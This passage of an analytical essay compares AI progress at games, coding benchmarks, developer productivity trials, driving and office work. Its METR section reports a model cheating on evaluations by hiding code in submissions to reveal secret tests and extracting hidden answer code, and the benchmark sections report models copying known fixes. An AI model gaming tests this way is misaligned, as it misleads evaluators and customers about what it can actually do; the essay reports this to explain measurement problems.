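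The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, including a fixed list of strategies. Real models may not be limited to such a list, since 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. But training may not have created these strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in 16 answers.

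The same mechanism affects what a model can do with many attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task in Reasoning Gym, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate in a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On mathematics problems, the trained model tended to solve more at the first attempt but fewer in 1,024 attempts. This matters for contest programming because systems such as AlphaCode and o1-ioi wrote thousands of programs and chose among them. A narrower model may make such a system worse even if the model's first answer is usually better.

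Although the paper doesn't cover games, its account fits the GlyphBench results fairly well. A player who has to cross a dungeon or solve a sliding puzzle benefits from listing the options, tracking what changes and checking each step against the rules. The same habits help with Reasoning Gym, whose problems state all their rules. To fix a bug in a repository, a model has to decide which of several hundred files to read and guess what the original programmer intended. Training on most of these games wouldn't make it more likely to choose good strategies for that. But some games reward careful exploration of unfamiliar places, so a different selection might have helped more.

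### Programming before new games

On the 303 shorter GlyphBench tasks, before any training on them, the larger Qwen3.8-27B did better than Qwen3.5-4B on 270, and its average score was 0.436 higher. Larger models usually program better too, so skill at games and skill at programming are probably positively correlated across many models.

Such a correlation would be weak evidence of skill transfer, since more parameters and more pretraining improve a model at almost everything. The training experiment separates transfer from this general improvement. A hundred updates raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on the games it trained on by about 0.3 points, a large part of the larger model's lead on the wider set of tasks, but didn't clearly improve its results on SWE-bench. A game score may indicate a model's general ability if the model hasn't been trained on games, but it is a much poorer guide to other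 abilities after such training.

Recent models also show that skill at programming can come well before skill at new games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must discover by trying things. In March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%, although language models already wrote much of the code at some companies. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and sometimes helps it keep notes.

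Results from Craftax, a survival game in GlyphBench, show a similar jump but also give a reason for caution. The player explores nine floors, gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had several OpenAI models play the full game and scored them by the percentage of the maximum reward they earned.

| Model | How the game appears | Reasoning effort | Score |
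|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The game's own text description | High | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pictures | High | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grid of symbols | High | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grid of symbols | Maximum | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grid of symbols | Maximum | 51.4% |

In all these runs, the harness gave the model advice about the current floor and helped it store plans and landmarks. Sol's scores are averages over five games, while Astra's comes from a single game of 2,304 steps, so the size of Astra's lead is uncertain.

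Sol's average score was about 38 times as high when the game was displayed as a grid of symbols as when it was displayed in the game's own text, with the same effort setting and help. The text lists all 99 visible squares by their coordinates, so the model has to reconstruct the map from the list. The grid shows directly which squares are next to each other, though it also gives the player's absolute position, which the text doesn't. A very low game score can therefore reflect a poor display as well as a lack of skill. This is less of a problem in programming, because code is already text and models' pretraining data contained a great deal of it.

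Even with some allowance for how the games were displayed, anyone who judged AI's programming ability by its ARC-AGI-3 results in March 2026 would have badly underestimated it. When AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, AI was strong at Go but poor at programming. So success at games has been neither sufficient nor necessary for success at programming.

These comparisons involve two kinds of skill at games. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games under one set of rules before it was tested. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player handles unfamiliar rules with very little practice. The 2016 survey's question about learning Go from a human amount of practice was closer to the second kind, and researchers correctly expected AI to do simple programming before it could learn Go that way.

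One explanation for the order is that a new game, unlike programming, has no written examples or automatic checks for a model to train on until somebody provides them. On this view, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to when machines will master it. Most people would find a simple new video game easier to learn than professional programming.

A less comfortable explanation is that models were weak at a skill that programmers also need but programming tests seldom measure. Suppose a shop asks a programmer to change an old, undocumented billing system. The programmer has to try things, watch what happens and work out the rules, much as in ARC-AGI-3. A model that can't learn an unfamiliar game this way may also struggle with the billing system, even if it writes excellent code when the rules are clear. If this explanation is right, the rise to 62.7% should come with a marked improvement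 at such work.

Comparing GPT-6 Astra with earlier models can't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI probably changed its size, data and training together. Finding out would take an experiment like GlyphBench's on a much stronger model. One copy would practise unfamiliar games, another would practise ordinary repository tasks using the same amount of computing, and a third would get no further training. All three would then try to change software whose rules they had to discover.

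## From contests and benchmarks to paid work

By 2025 AI had passed the contest puzzle, the lowest of the three bars for expert programming. Two people disagreed on the Effective Altruism Forum that year about what this meant for valuable work. One of them, a software engineer who had once competed at the IOI, had bet that no AI would win a gold medal there before 2027, and conceded 20 months early. After several such losses, the engineer had become suspicious of arguments that some task would be too hard for AI.

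The other writer accepted that sceptics had been wrong about chess, Go and StarCraft, but thought they had been right about useful jobs such as driving cars or working on an assembly line. The writer knew of no big practical application of deep reinforcement learning since AlphaGo. This overlooked AlphaDev's sorting routines and the RL that had just produced o1 and o3, though the economic value of either was hard to judge at the time.

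The engineer pointed to the rapid growth of the AI market. The sceptic replied that sales don't measure work done, since video games also sell well without doing anyone's job. The sceptic wanted economic statistics, company accounts or a scientific study showing that AI was doing programmers' work or making them more productive. Little such evidence existed then, but there is much more now, including tests built from real repositories and records of what paid programmers produce.

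### Two flawed tests of bug fixing

For about two years, AI companies measured progress on repository tasks mainly with SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 problems is based on a reported issue that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model's solution has to pass hidden tests. Some of these fail on the old code and pass once the problem is solved, and others check that existing features still work.

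OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Usually the tests required some detail that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the model has to make a tool take account of type hints in Python code. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem but picks another name fails. In other cases the tests checked for extra features. For example, one of the original code changes dealt with three bug reports, and the model had to pass the tests for all three after seeing only one.

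These faults limit the score. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody can solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The test was running out of solvable problems, so a rise of only six points in six months was little evidence that AI had stopped getting better at fixing bugs.

The audit also found the opposite error, which inflates scores. The projects are public, so models had seen some of the solutions during training. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original fix with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the description doesn't clearly call for but that appears in the project's later release notes.

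OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers counted 249. Some tests were again too strict, and others were too lax. The engineers thought an incomplete solution could pass in 9.4% of the tasks.

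If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with a score of 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests and cheating could each explain some of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

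The faults matter less for comparisons at lower scores, such as DeepSeek's, where the best was 49%. But a model that passes 80% of such tests can't necessarily do 80% of a programmer's repository tasks. OpenAI noted that the original reports were written for people who could discuss them at length, so the description, the tests and the accepted solution often don't match. A paid programmer who doesn't understand a request can ask about it.

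### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, the research group whose figures the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict, uses human time as its scale. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the method. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how often the model completes each one. It then estimates the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The fitted curve has roughly the form

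P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is 10 hours and *k* is 1. The model then completes 91% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of forty-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only for tasks of two and a half hours or less. So a horizon of 10 hours doesn't mean that an employer can hand over a day's work and expect to get it back finished.

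METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in late 2025. METR's (2026) result for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended on how METR treated cheating.

| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
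| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its early submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness.

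The values differ so much because METR has few very long tasks, and the model cheated on several of the most informative ones. Leaving those attempts out removes nearly all the evidence about long tasks, and the upper end of the interval then reaches more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The lowest value is about the same as the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

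METR's usual rule comes closest to what a customer wants, since a program that passes by reading the answers is useless. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if the instructions had been clearer. Horizons are mainly evidence about the second bar, repository-style tasks with a defined end and a way to score them, so to learn about professional software work, researchers have to watch people who do it.

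### Timing programmers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers. Each of them listed real tasks from an open-source project to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code on average, and had strict standards. Before a programmer started a task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most of those allowed to use it chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each and measured

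S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine learning experts expected cuts of 39% and 38%. AI instead increased the time by 19%. After the trial, the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Google had found the opposite a year earlier. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, with a large margin of error. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Becker and colleagues' programmers had spent years on their projects and knew conventions that an AI model would have to guess, whereas Google's engineers had no such familiarity with the assigned task. Becker and colleagues' trial also had only 16 people,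 and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before.

METR (2025) wrote that the more reliable lesson from its first trial was that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. It didn't conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results with a warning that they were unreliable.

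| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 | 21% less | Wide |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| METR, late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, late 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The trial ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

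In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, while AI cuts the other two from 20 hours each to two. AI therefore reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

The actual bias was probably smaller, since most programmers and most tasks stayed in the experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, starts from an overall time saving of 6% in METR's data and reaches about 20% with deliberately generous assumptions about the missing people and tasks. METR thinks programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

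Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but depend on people's own estimates. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI encourages people to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might now build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, even though the project had little need for it.

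METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

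The company hit its target in the tenth month. The average active programmer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after they began using it with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose one programmer starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, a factor of 1.5, while a coworker whose AI use doesn't change goes from 20 to 24, a factor of 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.2, or 1.25. By this kind of comparison, AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Part of the gain appeared when programmers first adopted the tools, and the rest built up as they used them more.

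The figure of 1.46 is uncertain because the programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and those who were getting busier anyway may have used it more. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average effects of just 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

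The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. This fits Becker and colleagues' result, since their programmers also worked on old, large projects. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason for the difference.

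Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests in the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work and reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end.

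Quality didn't visibly suffer. Programmers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures would miss code that proves hard to extend years later, as in the billing example. The company's spending on its main coding agent reached $856 per programmer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is far less than an engineer's salary, but it excludes the time people spent directing the agents and reviewing their work.

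Open-source projects show a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects on GitHub, which hosts code, and found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and typically a somewhat smaller share of those written with AI. For "fleet operators", contributors who appear to run many agents, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. People may also take longer to review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than code written by humans.

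### From commits to releases

A pull request is only a step towards something that a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub to measure AI's effect on both *commits*, the small sets of changes that programmers save as they work, and *releases*, the finished versions that a project makes available to its users. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The total gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The number of releases rose by only about 30%. In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

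They explain this with the idea of a weak link. If every release needs both code and human judgement, more code alone soon stops helping. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.25 for AI and human effort, which means that the two are very poor substitutes. A standard formula for output is

Y = (½ · A^ρ + ½ · H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

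where A is the work AI does and H is human effort. The equal weights of ½ are invented for this example. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by only 26%. If people also put in 10% more effort, the gain at the same level of AI work goes from 24% to 36%.

The estimate describes how teams worked with the tools they had. AI that could decide what to build, test it with users and approve the release would raise σ by replacing some of the human effort. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much into each one. Total app use may have stayed flat because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones.

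This study and the one by He and colleagues are both relevant to the third bar, professional software work. They show people producing more with AI rather than AI doing the job itself. At the company He and colleagues studied, humans still chose the work and were responsible for the result.

### Big jobs and big percentages

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was written in the programming language Zig. Its developers used AI to port it to another language, Rust, in 11 days. A team working by hand would probably have needed many months, so the port is evidence that AI can handle a very large piece of real software.

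But a port is unusually well specified, because the old program defines exactly what the new one has to do and the existing tests can check it. It is closer to a huge repository task than to building a new product, which requires first finding out what customers want. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it competes to sell models for this kind of work and has owned Bun since December 2025.

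Companies' claims about how much of their code AI writes need similar care. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. No outsider has checked this figure, but it is in line with the 90% figure for pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, which let independent researchers analyse its records.

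Neither company is typical. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits and estimated AI's share of Python functions in the United States at 29%. Amodei later said his prediction had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He had also said programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it. Those decisions may take most of the time and produce few lines, so AI's share of the code is a poor measure of its share of the job.

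In research, writing the code can fall far short of doing the job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected the resulting research both times. Two cases can't establish how often this happens. They do show that an agent can complete the programming in a project, including some work that paid engineers do, and still fail at what the programs were for.

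### Driving and robots

The sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum was thinking mainly of driving. In the years after AlphaGo's win, executives and engineers predicted that driverless cars would soon be everywhere. Cruise, one of the leading companies, has since closed its taxi service. But Waymo, which has the same parent company as DeepMind, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities and has published crash data suggesting that its cars are safer than human drivers.

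The engineer's side could count this as a late success. The sceptic objected that a company can choose easy areas, and that safety is only one part of driving well, since a parked car is also safe. Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for driving until 2022, said in October 2025 that driverless cars were far from finished and that remote staff helped them more than people realised.

Practice is much more expensive on the road than on a board. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the same forum, points out that AlphaStar needed far more training than a person does to reach a similar standard at StarCraft. DeepMind could run that much training because a lost game uses up only computing time. Simulators give cars some cheap practice but leave out much of what happens in traffic.

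Proving that a car is safe also takes much longer than holding a programming contest, which is over in five hours. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a fleet of driverless cars had exactly the same rate, its chance of covering 300 million miles without a death would be e⁻³, or about 5%. So even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 300 million miles before we could be 95% confident that it is less deadly than human drivers.

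AI has had less success with robots. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube using deep RL in simulation, much as it had for the video game Dota 2. The hand solved the cube from the hardest starting positions only 20% of the time. Covariant applied similar learning methods in warehouses and had some success at sorting objects into boxes, but other firms that tried to automate factory work with adaptable robots failed.

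### Office work

Most skilled work is done at a desk, so it should suit language models better. OpenAI's GDPval tests them on tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, drawn from 44 occupations. OpenAI says that experts in each field wrote the tasks privately and that trained reviewers judge the results as a whole. In September 2025, reviewers rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

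Results were very different on the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. The freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

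Models have improved considerably since then, so neither score is a good guide to what they can do today. The contrast between the two is more useful, because both tests used human judges and came out within weeks of each other. A GDPval task supplies the relevant documents and requires one finished piece of work, usually a few hours' worth. A freelance project is longer, and the agent may have to use several programs and produce files that fit together. If one file is missing or won't open, the client rejects the whole project. Many of the projects also involved visual work, such as animation, which an agent can't judge without watching it.

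METR found a similar difference when it compared time horizons across fields in July 2025. The best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more on software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required them to operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, but were growing about as fast. Progress was slower in driving, judging by figures for Tesla's cars.

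### Scores, examples or the cost of mistakes

These results suggest that how soon AI reached expert level in a type of work may have depended on whether a computer can score the task, how many human examples exist, or how serious a mistake would be. The table gives a rough judgement of each factor.

| Work | Automatic score | Human examples | Cost of a mistake | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
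| Contest programming | Nearly exact | Many | Almost none | Level with the best student teams, or better |
| Porting a program with good tests | Good | Many | Moderate | Very fast in one prominent case |
| Extending old company software | Partial | Many for code, few for the reasons | Often high | Small or uncertain gains |
| Self-contained office documents | None | Many | Varies | Rapid improvement |
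| Whole freelance projects | None | Finished work, but few records of the steps | Low to moderate | Very poor in 2025 |
| Driving | Partial | Very many | Very high | Paid service in some cities, years late |
| Household and factory robots | Partial | Few | Moderate to high | Slow |

Automatic scoring explains why AI became good at contests before it became good at maintaining old software. It doesn't explain why models improved so quickly at producing office documents, which no program can grade reliably, or why driving took so long even though a car's sensors record every collision. The progress on documents more likely came from pretraining on human writing.

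The supply of examples can't be the whole explanation either. Car companies have recorded enormous amounts of human driving and still needed many years to automate it. A shortage of examples explains slow progress in robotics much better. People have published billions of lines of code, but hardly any records of how fingers press and move when folding a shirt.

The danger of mistakes helps to explain why AI has to be more reliable to drive a taxi than to write code. A bad pull request only wastes a reviewer's time, provided that the reviewer notices the mistake, so companies can use coding AI that is often wrong. The same reasoning might explain the small gains in older repositories, because more customers usually depend on old code. But it doesn't explain why agents also failed to produce good animations and research papers, since mistakes there don't hurt anyone.

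The three causes affect one another. When mistakes do little harm, a developer can let a model practise more and accept a less reliable score. This makes the causes hard to separate by comparing whole occupations, which differ in many ways. Comparing similar tasks within programming would separate them better. Agents could be asked to make the same kind of change, in the same language and with equally good tests, to a hobbyist's game, a shop's website and the controls of a medical device. If they did equally well on all three but people let them work alone only on the game, the harm a mistake could do would be limiting AI's use more than any lack of ability. If the agents also did worse on the medical device, the explanation would have to include something they lacked, such as knowledge that its engineers had never written down.
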